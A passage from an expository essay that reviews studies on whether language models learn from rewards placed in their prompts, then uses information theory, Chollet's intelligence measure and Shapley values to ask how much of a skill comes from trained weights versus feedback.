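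### Improvement with scores in the prompt

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) claim that reinforcement learning emerges in language models at test time. They prompt the model with its earlier attempts and the reward for each, followed by an instruction. In the main version, they alternate between asking for something completely different and asking for an answer that will earn a higher reward. The model gets no feedback on its attempts besides the rewards.

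They compared this method with Best-of-N, which samples independent attempts and keeps the best. They also compared it with Self-Refine and Reflexion, in which the model writes a critique of each attempt and reads it before the next attempt. The tasks included the Game of 24, where the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, and ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments that awards up to 100 points for reaching subgoals.

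| | Game of 24 (GPT-4.1) | ScienceWorld (GPT-4.1 mini) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the prompt | 90% | 88 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |
| Best-of-N | 49% | 75 |

These figures record the best result so far, so a Game of 24 problem counts as solved if any of 50 attempts solved it. GPT-4.1 also wrote short passages around four given sentences. An automated judge preferred the passages written with rewards over Self-Refine's 86% of the time and over Reflexion's 59% of the time.

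In the Game of 24 and the writing task, GPT-4.1 itself produced the rewards, under a different prompt. These rewards added no information from outside the model's weights, though they may have helped the model use its own judgement. In ScienceWorld, the rewards came from the game, so they could provide information the model didn't already have.

To check whether the rewards mattered, Song and his co-authors set all of them to 0. In a separate test, they showed no rewards and asked for a different answer each time. In both cases, the best result so far was lower than with the real rewards. But neither test isolates the effect of the rewards. Setting them all to 0 falsely marks good attempts as failures, and the other test changed the instruction as well as the rewards. And since the model generated new attempts in each condition, the prompts soon contained different attempts too.

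### False rewards

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, controlled the rewards more carefully. They used ScienceWorld and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes. Qwen-3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, repeatedly attempted 40 tasks from each set. Its prompt contained earlier attempts with true rewards, random rewards, no rewards, or flipped rewards that labelled the best attempts as the worst.

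The model clearly beat independent attempts on all three sets when the prompt showed true rewards, and it did about as well with random rewards or none. Flipped rewards made it slightly worse on the programming problems, but it still did much better than with no earlier attempts in the prompt.

The averages do not rule out a modest effect. On MBPP+, the final score was 0.028 higher with true rewards than with random ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% confidence interval, −0.042 to 0.098, is compatible with both no effect and a gain of almost 0.1.

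When Kwon and colleagues removed the rewards from the programming prompts, only the problem and the model's own programs remained. The model still improved without any outside information, so the weights must account for that improvement. In ScienceWorld, however, each recorded attempt includes the game's replies to the model's actions, so removing the rewards leaves most of the feedback in place.

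Damaging the code in the earlier attempts barely changed the model's score. On MBPP+, the model scored 0.245 with its own history in the prompt, 0.243 after the researchers shuffled the lines of each program, and 0.242 after they inserted an error that stopped it from running. With attempts at a different problem, the score fell to 0.122. The damage may have had little effect because a broken program can still show the model a useful function or approach.

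Kwon and colleagues then removed another source of variation by showing the same five attempts under every reward condition. They tested six models on 30 problems from each programming set, which gave 360 problem-model pairs.

| Result | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement over independent attempts | 213 | 59.2% |
| Improvement, but true rewards did no better than random or flipped ones | 133 | 36.9% |
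| Improvement, and true rewards did better than both | 14 | 3.9% |

They also measured how strongly a reward affects the model's tendency to repeat an attempt. For an attempt $\tau^*$ in the memory $M$, they calculated

$$\Delta(\tau^*) = \log \pi_\theta(\tau^* \mid q, M) - \log \pi_\theta(\tau^* \mid q, M \setminus \{\tau^*\})$$

averaged over the words and word fragments in the attempt. This is the increase in the attempt's log-probability when the model can see it. For the lowest-scoring attempt, the increase was 0.416 without any rewards. Attaching the true low reward reduced it to 0.360, and a false high reward raised it to 0.474. Both changes go in the direction that reinforcement learning would predict, but the larger one, 0.058, is only about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt at all.

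The model also kept repeating attempts after the researchers marked them all as failures. It reproduced a program from its memory in about 27% of its answers, compared with 30.5% when the rewards were true and 16.3% when it saw no attempts. An explicit instruction to try something different had almost no effect.

### How far these results go

The count of 14 understates the possible influence of rewards, because a tie with random or flipped rewards puts a pair in the middle row of the table. If all three conditions produce perfect programs, the problem can't show whether rewards matter, but it still counts as evidence that they don't.

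A simple calculation suggests that ties were common. The model improved with true rewards in 147 pairs. If rewards had no effect and ties never occurred, true rewards would beat both alternatives by chance in at least a third of these pairs, or about 49. They did so in only 14, so there were many ties or true rewards did harm. In the earlier experiment, where each condition built up its own memory, about half of the improvements on MBPP+ counted as sensitive to rewards under the same rule.

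The 14% figure also depends on the comparison, since it measures the change from a prompt without rewards. Changing the worst attempt's reward from true to false moves the effect from 0.360 to 0.474, a difference equal to 27% of 0.416. For the best attempt, the reward added more than exposure did, although the percentages are all small. The model reproduced that attempt in 1.1% of answers when it saw no attempts, in 1.8% when it saw them without rewards, and in 3.0% when it saw them with the true rewards.

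Two further results suggest that the form of the prompt matters. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numerical rewards in ScienceWorld with words such as "failure" and "partial success", flipping them did lower performance. When the model wrote a short thought before its program, it reproduced the best attempt in 5.7% of answers and the worst in 1.3%, compared with 3.0% and 2.5% without the thought. Kwon and colleagues didn't combine the written thought with false rewards, so the model may have been relying on the programs themselves rather than their scores.

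These results therefore conflict less directly with Song and colleagues' than they seem to. Song and colleagues' main results come from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, while Kwon and colleagues used open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and mid-range commercial ones such as GPT-5-mini. Song and colleagues' Game of 24 prompt included a reward for each step of the solution. Kwon and colleagues gave one number for a whole program or ScienceWorld episode, which makes it harder to work out what earned the reward. They also told the model in ScienceWorld to reply with a single action and no explanation.

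Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no very large models, and none trained specifically for in-context reinforcement learning. Algorithm distillation and RL² agents, which are trained this way, may use rewards quite differently. But for the models they tested, their experiment is better controlled than Song and colleagues'. Song and colleagues show that large models improve when their prompts contain rewarded attempts, but their tests don't establish how much of the improvement depends on the rewards being correct.

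A partial replication falls between the two. *TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen2.5-7B answer questions similar to the target question. After each answer, the model received a message saying whether it matched the majority of its own answers, then wrote a comment on its reasoning. With genuine messages, its accuracy on one benchmark ranged from 70% to 71.5%. With spurious messages, it was mostly below 69%, but still above that of the plain model. Since the message also shaped the written comment, a false one changed much more of the prompt than changing a single number would.

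The largest reported gain is hard to attribute to rewards. On AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, accuracy rose from 7.9% to 18.8%. The majority answers used for the reward messages were right 16.6% of the time, and a majority vote also chose the final answer, so voting may explain most of the rise. The messages were correct 72% of the time, but for a model with 7.9% accuracy, labeling every answer "wrong" would be correct about 92% of the time.

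### When the answer is not already likely

A programming problem describes what a correct program must do, so a model that understands the description can recognise many of its own mistakes without a score. This makes the reward partly redundant. In a bandit task, only the rewards show which arm is better, and Wang and colleagues' agent fell to chance without them. Kwon and colleagues similarly note that the reported successes come mostly from tasks where the model can already produce good attempts. Rewards should matter more when the prompt doesn't determine the answer and the model is unlikely to guess it.

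Song and colleagues tested something close to this by giving GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and asking it to reproduce their abstracts. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the attempt. The best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44, Self-Refine reached 0.45 and Reflexion 0.46. With rewards in the prompt, the model reached 0.59 over 200 attempts.

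This is their best evidence that rewards can supply something the weights lack, because each score depends on a text the model has never seen. But the measure doesn't penalise extra words, so a model could raise its score by writing longer abstracts that include more of the likely words. Running the same test with random rewards would show how much of the gain depends on the scores.

Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger (2025), in *PARL*, did use random rewards. GPT-4o played three simple games for 100 episodes each, with all earlier states, actions and rewards in its prompt. They then tested it over another 100 episodes. The maximum score per episode was 1 in Blackjack and in Frozen Lake, where the player must cross a grid of slippery ice without falling into a hole.

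| History in the prompt | Blackjack | Frozen Lake | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.66 | −696.6 |
| Random rewards | −0.12 | 0 | −807.5 |
| No history | −0.07 | 0 | −568.9 |

Random rewards removed the benefit of experience in Blackjack and left the model slightly worse than with no history. The gap of 0.32 between true and random rewards is about 2.4 standard errors, so luck probably doesn't explain all of it. Luck must explain some of it, though, because even the best strategy for drawing cards loses slightly in the long run. In Taxi, where the agent has to collect and deliver a passenger, the model never learned the task, and a long history made it worse.

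The Frozen Lake results fit the idea that rewards matter more when the model doesn't already have the answer. GPT-4o never reached the goal without a history, and it succeeded about two thirds of the time with a history that showed true rewards. But that history contained successful routes and the one with random rewards did not, so GPT-4o might have copied a successful route whatever its score. Separating these explanations would require scrambling only the rewards in the successful history and testing the model again, as Kwon and colleagues did with programs.

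*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) reports how well Llama learned text classification labels from rewards. On one version of Banking77, a set of customer questions for a bank, one method raised accuracy from 3% to 58%, against an upper bound of 78%. With the simplest method, accuracy stayed at about 2%. The model could therefore learn answers that it almost never gave at first, but this depended heavily on the method.

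### Reward signals inside the model

Even if rewards barely change a model's answers, the model may still process them. Song and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen3-32B the same attempts with randomly assigned rewards of 1 or 10. They measured how strongly each of 2,048 attention heads, the components that select which earlier text to use, attended to each attempt. In 597 heads, attention varied with the reward, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Some heads attended more to attempts with high rewards, and others to those with low rewards. The reward clearly affects the model's processing, as Kwon and colleagues also found, but this doesn't show that the model uses the reward to improve.

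Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, went further by looking for a specific learning signal and interfering with it. The signal is the error that temporal difference learning corrects. For the estimated value $Q$ of an action, it is

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

The error is positive when the reward $r$ and the prospects in the next state $s'$ are better than expected, and negative when they are worse.

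The first task required two choices in a row. The model chose left or right to enter one of two states, received no reward, and then chose left or right again for a reward, so it had to learn that its first choice affected the later reward. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters did better than chance and often found the best route, while the version with 8 billion parameters stayed roughly at chance. A learning algorithm that accounts for later rewards predicted the larger model's choices better than one that uses only immediate rewards.

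To find the error signal, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a small number of active features. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal difference error. When they switched it off, the model earned less reward and its choices were less similar to those of a temporal difference learner. Switching off the feature least related to the error did not reduce that similarity.

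Another of their tests resembles Kwon and colleagues' experiment with fixed attempts. Llama predicted the next move of an agent learning to cross a grid, given the agent's earlier moves and rewards. For identical sequences of moves, it predicted better when the rewards were correct than when they were random, so the rewards influenced its predictions. But predicting another learner's moves is a different skill from choosing good moves.

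The same kind of signal also appeared when Llama predicted the next step of a random walk through a network of named points, a task with no rewards. Temporal difference errors are useful for predicting sequences in general, so finding them doesn't by itself show that a model is learning from rewards. The two-choice task gives stronger evidence, because switching off the feature made the model earn less reward.

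Demircan and colleagues' results may help explain why the other studies disagree. Their 70-billion-parameter model learned from rewards in a task where little else could guide it, but their 8-billion-parameter model, similar in size to the open models that Kwon and colleagues used, did not. Model size and type of task could both matter, but none of these studies varied the two together while also scrambling the rewards.

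### Training language models to use their attempts

Instead of hoping that a language model already knows how to learn from its attempts, researchers can train it to do so. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, introduced LaMer, which applies the idea behind RL² to Qwen3-4B. The model attempts the same task up to three times and writes a reflection after each failure. Training credits the actions in attempt $n$ with the later rewards in that attempt, $g_t^{(n)}$, and with the rewards in subsequent attempts:

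$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

As in RL², this makes exploration worthwhile. The factor $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, set to 0.6 by default, controls how much later attempts count.

Before this training, reflection hardly helped Qwen3-4B. In the puzzle game Sokoban, it solved 12.1% of levels within three attempts when it reflected on its failures, and 12.9% when it did not. In MineSweeper the figures were 9.8% and 8.6%. LaMer outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points in Sokoban, 14 in MineSweeper and 19 in an online shopping task. Both methods trained on the same number of attempts, but in ordinary reinforcement learning each attempt was independent of the others.

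This intervention on the learner supports the interaction answer because outer training changed how much the model could achieve over several attempts. It doesn't show how much the model relies on the reward itself. A successful attempt ends the trial, so the model can infer from getting a second attempt that the first one failed. Ordinary observations in the games, such as the numbers uncovered in MineSweeper, also give the model a lot of information.

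*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to turn rewards into advice. The model reads what happened after each step of an attempt and writes advice for that step. Adding the advice to the prompt changes the probabilities of the possible actions, and the change provides an estimate of how much better each action is than the current policy's average:

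$$\hat{A}(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s, \text{advice})}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} + c(s)$$

Here $\beta$ sets the scale and $c(s)$ is the same for every action in a state. In a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other, this method needed about a hundredth as many samples as the standard approach, which averages rewards over many attempts. Much of that reduction probably comes from the weights, since a model that already encodes that keys open doors needs little evidence to recommend fetching the key first.

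Random rewards can also affect models differently when training changes the weights. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of the OLMo-2 language model trained on the same attempts with the same random rewards, but their results differed. The rewards contained no information about which attempts were correct, so the difference had to come from what each checkpoint had learned before.

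## How much of a skill can the feedback supply?

A score in a prompt may be a single digit, while the program or route it helps to improve takes far more text to write down. Information theory measures both in bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Counting bits gives an upper limit on what feedback can contribute to a skill, and a rough idea of how much the learner must already have had.

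### Entropy, mutual information and the limit

The entropy of a task, $H(T)$, measures uncertainty about which task the learner faces. With $N$ equally likely tasks, it is $\log_2 N$ bits, so it is one bit for the two mirror-image bandits. A payout from the left arm raises the probability that left is the good arm from 1/2 to 3/4, and a failed pull lowers it to 1/4. Both results leave 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so one pull supplies 0.19 bits about the task. This average reduction in uncertainty is the mutual information between the task and the feedback, $I(T;D_T)$.

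Once outer training ends and the weights are frozen, the new task can affect the agent only through the feedback. Write $\pi_T$ for the agent's final policy. Then

$$I(T;\pi_T) \;\le\; I(T;D_T) \;\le\; H(D_T)$$

The final policy can't contain more information about the new task than the feedback did, and the feedback can't contain more than its own entropy. The first limit follows from the data-processing inequality and holds for any learner whose random choices are independent of the task. Feedback here means every input that depends on the task, including labels and instructions.

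The limit applies only to information that identifies the task. A policy can contain any amount of other information, such as how a grid works, and all of it can come from the weights.

### Counting bits in Dark Room

In Dark Room, the 9×9 grid with a hidden goal, identifying the goal's square takes $\log_2 81$, or about 6.3 bits, if all 81 squares are equally likely.

Laskin and colleagues gave the agent five actions: a step left, right, up or down, or staying put. A policy for the room can be written as a table that assigns one of these actions to each of the 81 squares. There are roughly $4 \times 10^{56}$ such tables, so specifying an arbitrary one takes $81 \times \log_2 5$, or about 188 bits. Feedback about the goal can supply at most 6.3 of those bits.

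But 188 bits overstates what a good policy needs, because many tables are equally good. In each of the 64 squares that share neither a row nor a column with the goal, two steps lead closer to it, which removes 64 bits and leaves about 124. Every episode also starts in the centre, so most squares don't matter once the agent knows where to go. Suppose the goal is three squares to the right and three up. The agent has to choose correctly on six squares and then stay on the seventh, and there are 20 shortest routes. A random table succeeds with probability $20/5^7$, or about 1 in 3,900, which corresponds to 12 bits.

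A learner that tried one random table per episode would need about 3,900 episodes on average to find one that goes straight to this goal. The trained agent can check every square in a few episodes. Outer training has already encoded how the rooms work in the weights, so the agent only has to search 81 destinations instead of all the possible tables.

The rewards supply the 6.3 bits unevenly. After one miss, 80 squares remain and the uncertainty has fallen by only 0.02 bits. Forty misses together supply about one bit. If the next square is rewarded, that reward supplies the other 5.4 bits.

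The same feedback gives an untrained learner more information than it gives a trained agent. The untrained learner doesn't yet know that "left" lowers the first coordinate, so each move also teaches it something about the grid. The trained agent can already predict the coordinates, so it learns nothing from them.

More outer training can't remove the limit. Suppose we replace the rewards with three yes-or-no answers about the goal's location. There are eight possible sets of answers, so the agent can respond with at most eight different routes, each ending at one goal. It will therefore walk straight to the goal in at most 8 of the 81 rooms.

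The model also has to learn the prior from its training tasks. Laskin and colleagues varied the number of these tasks in Dark Key-to-Door. Transformers trained on 18 or fewer didn't learn at all on new tasks. Those trained on 37 to 151 learned a little, and the best had trained on 1,212 or 2,424 of the 6,561 possible tasks.

### An exchange rate between prior and data

An experiment with artificial languages shows how many examples good starting weights can replace. In *Universal linguistic inductive biases via meta-learning*, McCoy, Grant and colleagues (2020) used MAML to find starting weights for a recurrent network that learns how a language divides words into syllables. Each language has a ranking of four preferences: syllables should begin with a consonant, syllables should not end with a consonant, speakers should not add sounds, and speakers should not drop sounds. In one such language,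 "un" becomes "u.ne" because avoiding a final consonant matters more than avoiding an added vowel.

After 100 examples from a new language, the network with meta-learned starting weights produced exactly the right output for 98.8% of test words, compared with 6.5% for the same network with random starting weights. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the randomly initialised network needed roughly 20,000 examples, about 19,900 more than the meta-learned network needed on this family of languages.

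One hundred examples could be enough because a language in this experiment is defined by a few choices: one of eight distinct rankings, two to four of 20 consonants, two to four of 10 vowels, and the two sounds used for insertions. If the choices are uniform, they take only about 26 bits to specify. The random network also had to learn everything else, including which sounds are consonants. McCoy and colleagues tested whether the meta-trained network could already distinguish consonants from vowels by using only sounds that had not appeared in the new language's examples. The network still did well, so its weights must have encoded the distinction. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes these starting weights as universal factors shared across the languages.

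Meta-training drew on 20,000 languages, each with 100 examples to learn from and 100 to test on, so one full pass uses 4 million examples. Meta-training saves 19,900 examples per new language, so it would take about 200 new languages to save as many examples as one pass uses.

The number of examples that meta-training saves also depends on the language. The meta-trained network needed 5.6 times as many examples to learn languages built on different preferences from those used in training as it did for languages built on the same ones. For the random network, the ratio was only 1.2. Meta-training still helped with the unfamiliar kinds of language, but less. Accuracy fell to 59% on words of six sounds, one more than the longest in meta-training.

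### Starting weights or architecture?

McCoy and colleagues used the same architecture for both networks, so their comparison can't show how much the architecture contributed. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained 430 models from four families to find out. Their method learns both a starting value and a step size for each weight, so part of the advantage may come from the update rule.

On an easy task, meta-training greatly reduced the differences between architectures. The networks had to learn a rule such as "red and square" from five labelled objects, each with four features. With random starting weights and 200 training steps, accuracy ranged from 63.5% to 73.4%, depending on the architecture and input format. With meta-learned starting weights and a single step, it ranged from 82.3% to 85.8%.

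The differences were more persistent on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. In this test, a network sees five examples of each of 20 new characters, and random guessing gives 5% accuracy.

| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Meta-learned start, 1 step |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 73.6% | 94.9% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 28.5% | 75.3% |
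| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 8.3% | 26.0% |

Meta-training brought the transformer close to the convolutional network, whose design already suits images, but the LSTM stayed far behind. The convolutional network also lost the least accuracy when meta-training covered only some alphabets. Some of the apparent contribution of the meta-trained weights therefore depends on an architecture that people chose.

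### Feedback without any prior

The no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning implies that feedback alone supports no generalisation. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s that every learner is right on an average of 50% of the examples it hasn't seen, across all possible two-class problems (as stated in Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*).

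A small case shows the idea of the proof. Suppose there are three pictures, each labelled 0 or 1, and the learner sees two of the labels. Whatever those two labels are, one possible labeling makes the third 0 and another makes it 1. If all eight labelings are equally likely, the mutual information between the seen labels and the unseen one is zero. Dark Room would be like this if someone had picked the correct action for each square independently at random. Success on one square would then give no information about the next, and the agent would need all 188 bits.

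This rules out the most literal form of the feedback answer, in which the learner contributes nothing. But it doesn't show that the learner needs a prior made for the task, or that the prior must come from outer training. Goldblum and colleagues point out that the theorem averages over problems that almost all lack patterns. At most 1 in 512 strings of a given length can be compressed by ten bits or more, whereas real datasets compress well. A general preference for simple patterns could therefore help on many unrelated problems.

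Researchers found a preference for simplicity in networks with no relevant training. Language models with random weights favoured simple number sequences. Convolutional networks, which were designed for images, also generalised on tables of advertising clicks and airline delays after the researchers rearranged the tables into pictures. So a weaker form of the feedback answer is still defensible, in which a generic learner biased towards simplicity gets the rest of the skill from its data. The 20,000 examples in the language experiment give an idea of how much data this can take.

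### Discounting what the learner started with

If priors can replace data, a high score doesn't show how well a system learns. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, warns that unlimited priors or unlimited training data let developers "buy" performance on any task. He proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system turns both into new skill:

$$\text{contribution of a task} = \text{average of}\; \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

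The terms rest on Kolmogorov complexity, $K(s)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs $s$. Let $S$ be the shortest program that performs the task well enough. A system's priors are the fraction of $S$ that its initial state already accounts for:

$$P = \frac{K(S) - K(S \mid \text{initial system})}{K(S)}$$

Experience measures the further reduction from each piece of data that is relevant and new to the system. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of $S$ that still has to be worked out given both the initial system and the simplest program that fits the training situations. A system that starts with the answer therefore gets little credit for using it.

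Chollet's measure suits Dark Room better than the 188-bit table does, because the shortest solution is a rule such as "walk to this column and row, then stay". The trained agent's priors cover the general part of the rule, and experience supplies the coordinates. The exact fractions are less meaningful, because they depend on the programming language used to write the solution, even when the agent and room stay the same. If the general part takes 94 bits and the coordinates take 6, priors account for 94% of the solution. In a language where the general part takes 44 bits and the coordinates still take 6, priors account for 88%.

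It is also unclear which priors to discount. Chollet wants to control for knowledge about the world but not for priors about how to learn, which he regards as part of intelligence. He admits that the boundary is subjective, because knowledge about the world also makes new skills easier to acquire. The boundary matters for a meta-trained agent because a habit of searching a grid systematically could count as either kind of prior. His formula doesn't settle the question, because it conditions on the entire initial system, including the learning procedure. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence reduces to it.

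### Measuring a learner by its predictions

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Chollet's quantities can't be computed exactly. Prequential coding offers something we can measure. Imagine sending a dataset to someone who has the same learner as you. You send the first item, both train the learner on it, and you use its predictions to compress the second item. You then train on both and compress the third, and so on. A well-predicted item costs few bits. With $p_i$ for the learner's predictions after $i$ items, the total is

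$$L(D) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} -\log_2 p_i(d_{i+1})$$

The same bandit results can have different code lengths for different learners. Suppose a machine pays out on 12 of 16 pulls, and three learners predict the results in different ways.

| Learner | Length of the record |
|---|---|
| Always predicts a 50% chance | 16.0 bits |
| Ideal learner, any payout probability equally likely | 14.9 bits |
| Ideal learner for the two mirror-image worlds | 14.0 bits |

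The data are identical, so the differences come from the learners. The second learner adapts to the results, which saves 1.1 bits. The third also starts with the information that the probability is either 25% or 75%, which saves another 0.9 bits.

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024) show in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that this total is exactly the loss used to train a transformer to predict the next item from its context. Such outer training therefore favors weights that learn quickly from few examples, on average across the training tasks. To test this, they trained a second set of transformers to predict items already in the context instead of new ones. These transformers fitted overcomplicated curves and did worse on new points when contexts were short, but did as well as the first set when contexts were long.

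A learner that has memorised the data can also produce a short code. A complete account has to add the length of the learner's own description, $K(\text{learner})$, which for a large network could far exceed any reduction in code length on one dataset. Elmoznino and colleagues rely on many different training datasets to discourage memorisation, but they don't measure $K(\text{learner})$ directly.

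Elmoznino and colleagues also compared their transformers with networks that started from random weights and learned each task by gradient descent. The transformers did better with few examples, but the gap closed as examples accumulated. On Mastermind, where the learner has to infer a hidden eight-digit code from the scores of random guesses, gradient descent eventually overtook the transformers. They suggest this is because a transformer has only one pass through its layers to learn from the context, whereas gradient descent can keep working on the same data. GPT-4, given the rules and examples in a prompt, did worse than a baseline that predicted how often each score had appeared. GPT-4 dates from 2023, but this result is a clear case of broad training failing to provide a useful prior for a particular game.

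### Is the genome too small?

People have applied the same accounting to animals, with evolution as the outer loop and learning within a lifetime as the inner loop. The human genome has about 3 billion positions with four possible letters each, so it can hold about 6 billion bits. The brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections. Even at one bit per connection, the genome is more than 10,000 times too small to list them all.

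Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behaviour is innate because the genome, though it can't list the brain's connections, can encode compact rules for wiring them. Spiders hunt from birth, and a colt walks within hours. Young deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador calls the compression of wiring into rules the "genomic bottleneck". In a later paper, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, the bottleneck also acts as a regulariser that favours simple, reusable circuits.

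Dark Room shows why Zador's reply answers the argument from size. A short rule generates a good 188-bit table, so specifying one doesn't take 188 bits. Likewise, the number of connections in a brain doesn't set a minimum length for the instructions for building it.

A better argument against innate adult skills is Chollet's point that natural selection passes information into the genome very slowly, and only about features of the world that stay stable for a long time and affect survival. He therefore expects humans to have little innate knowledge that other primates lack. By the same reasoning, a genome can't specify the streets of a particular city, however much information it can hold. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also gives learning the larger role in his posts on evolution as an outer loop. He compares the genome to the source code of a learning program, and a lifetime of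 learning to the training run that sets the weights.

These positions are partly compatible. Zador's strongest examples are newborn animals, but he says that humans spend longer learning than perhaps any other species. He also describes cases where the two sources combine. Young rats form place cells, neurons that fire at a particular location, the first time they explore outside the nest. The tendency to form this map is innate, while its contents depend on where the rat has been. The trained agent in Dark Room combines the two sources in much the same way.

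### What a count of bits leaves out

A single bit of feedback can select a skill of any size. Suppose outer training taught one network to play both chess and Go, and a one-bit label indicates which game to play. The network then makes thousands of good moves, but the same bit would select between two trivial habits if those were all the weights contained. The label's size also doesn't show its causal effect, which is how much worse the network would play without it.

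At the other extreme, a long message can contain a complete solution. If we put the full action table for a room into an agent's context, the agent only has to look up its current square and copy the action. It could follow any table, including one that wasn't used in training. The route would come from the message, with the weights supplying the ability to read a table.

Even a complete solution is useless to a learner that can't read it. An encrypted note that identifies the goal in Dark Room contains all 6.3 bits, but it helps only an agent that can decrypt it. Bencomo and colleagues found a less artificial example in modular arithmetic, where a network has to learn the remainders left by a hidden divisor. They meta-trained networks on divisors from 1 to 20 and tested them on divisors from 21 to 40. In one test, the 100 examples covered every whole number from 0 to 99, so the feedback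 was a slightly noisy copy of the entire answer.

The meta-trained networks' mean squared error was below 0.3 on familiar divisors and between 52 and 113 on new ones. After the same single training step, randomly initialised networks also did poorly on the new divisors, but their errors, between 38 and 51, were lower than the meta-trained networks' in all seven combinations of architecture and input format. Plots of one meta-trained LSTM, given 20 examples, show it fitting curves like those for the divisors it had trained on, even though the examples did not match them.

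## Can credit be divided between weights and feedback?

Counting bits can show that a message was too short to specify a skill, but not how much of the skill to credit to the message. Dividing the credit is a causal question about how the skill would have differed with different weights or different feedback. The simplest experiment is to remove each in turn.

Suppose an agent can score between 0 and 100 on a new task, and an experimenter runs it with and without outer training, and with and without feedback.

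| Invented scores | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained weights | 0 | 0 |
| Trained weights | 10 | 90 |

If we start with neither and add the trained weights first, they raise the score by 10, and the feedback then raises it by another 80. If we add the feedback first, the score doesn't change, and the trained weights then raise it by 90. So the weights get credit for 10 or 90 points, and the feedback for 80 or 0, depending only on the order. The weights add 10 points on their own, and the other 80 appear only when both are present, which statisticians call the interaction.

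### Splitting the interaction

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings when each member's contribution depends on who else has already joined. His method averages each member's contribution over every possible order of joining. Write $v$ for the score, $W$ for the trained weights and $F$ for the feedback. Then

$$\phi_W = \tfrac12\big[v(W)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(W,F)-v(F)\big]=\tfrac12(10)+\tfrac12(90)=50$$

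$$\phi_F = \tfrac12\big[v(F)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(W,F)-v(W)\big]=\tfrac12(0)+\tfrac12(80)=40$$

The shares of 50 points for the weights and 40 for the feedback depend on the four axioms that single out Shapley's rule, so they are not purely measurements. The shares must add up to the total. A member who never changes the score gets nothing. If a game is the sum of two others, each member's share is the sum of its shares in those two. Interchangeable members get equal shares, which is the symmetry axiom.

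Our table is the sum of two simpler games. In one, the trained weights earn 10 points whether or not there is feedback, so they get all 10. In the other, 80 points appear when both factors are present and none otherwise. Neither factor achieves anything alone in this second game, so they are interchangeable, and symmetry gives each of them 40. No test of the agent produced that even split. If we drop symmetry and keep the other three axioms, we can give any fraction $\lambda$ of the interaction to the weights:

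$$\phi_W = 10 + 80\lambda, \qquad \phi_F = 80(1-\lambda)$$

With $\lambda = 3/4$, the weights get 70 points and the feedback gets 20. More runs of the agent could make the four scores more precise, but couldn't determine which $\lambda$ is right. Symmetry is a sensible rule for sharing money among people with equal claims, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a network and a record of rewards, because neither has any claims.

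Very different agents can also have the same Shapley values. Suppose another agent scores 50 with trained weights alone, 40 with feedback alone and 90 with both. Its Shapley values are again 50 and 40, but because its weights and feedback don't interact, each value equals what that factor achieves alone. Without its trained weights, this agent would still score 40, whereas the first agent would score 0.

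The shares also change if we count the factors differently. Feedback includes observations and rewards. Suppose the first agent needs both, along with its trained weights, to score above 10 points. If we treat observations and rewards as separate factors, symmetry splits the 80 points equally among the three factors. The weights' share drops from 50 to about 37, and the combined share of the feedback rises from 40 to about 53, even though the scores haven't changed.

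In real experiments, the split also depends on which untrained network is used for comparison, because a network can't run without weights. Raghu and colleagues' image classifier, tested with five examples per class, reached 62.2% accuracy with a trained body and 43.2% with a random one, while guessing gives 20%. Measured from 20%, the Shapley values are 9.5 points for outer training and 32.7 for the labels. If the untrained network instead had all its weights set to zero, every picture would produce the same features, labels would be useless without training, and each factor would get 21.1 points. The random network did better than guessing because its convolutional design already suits pictures, so much of the 32.7 points credited to the labels depends on the architecture.

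### Bricks and mortar

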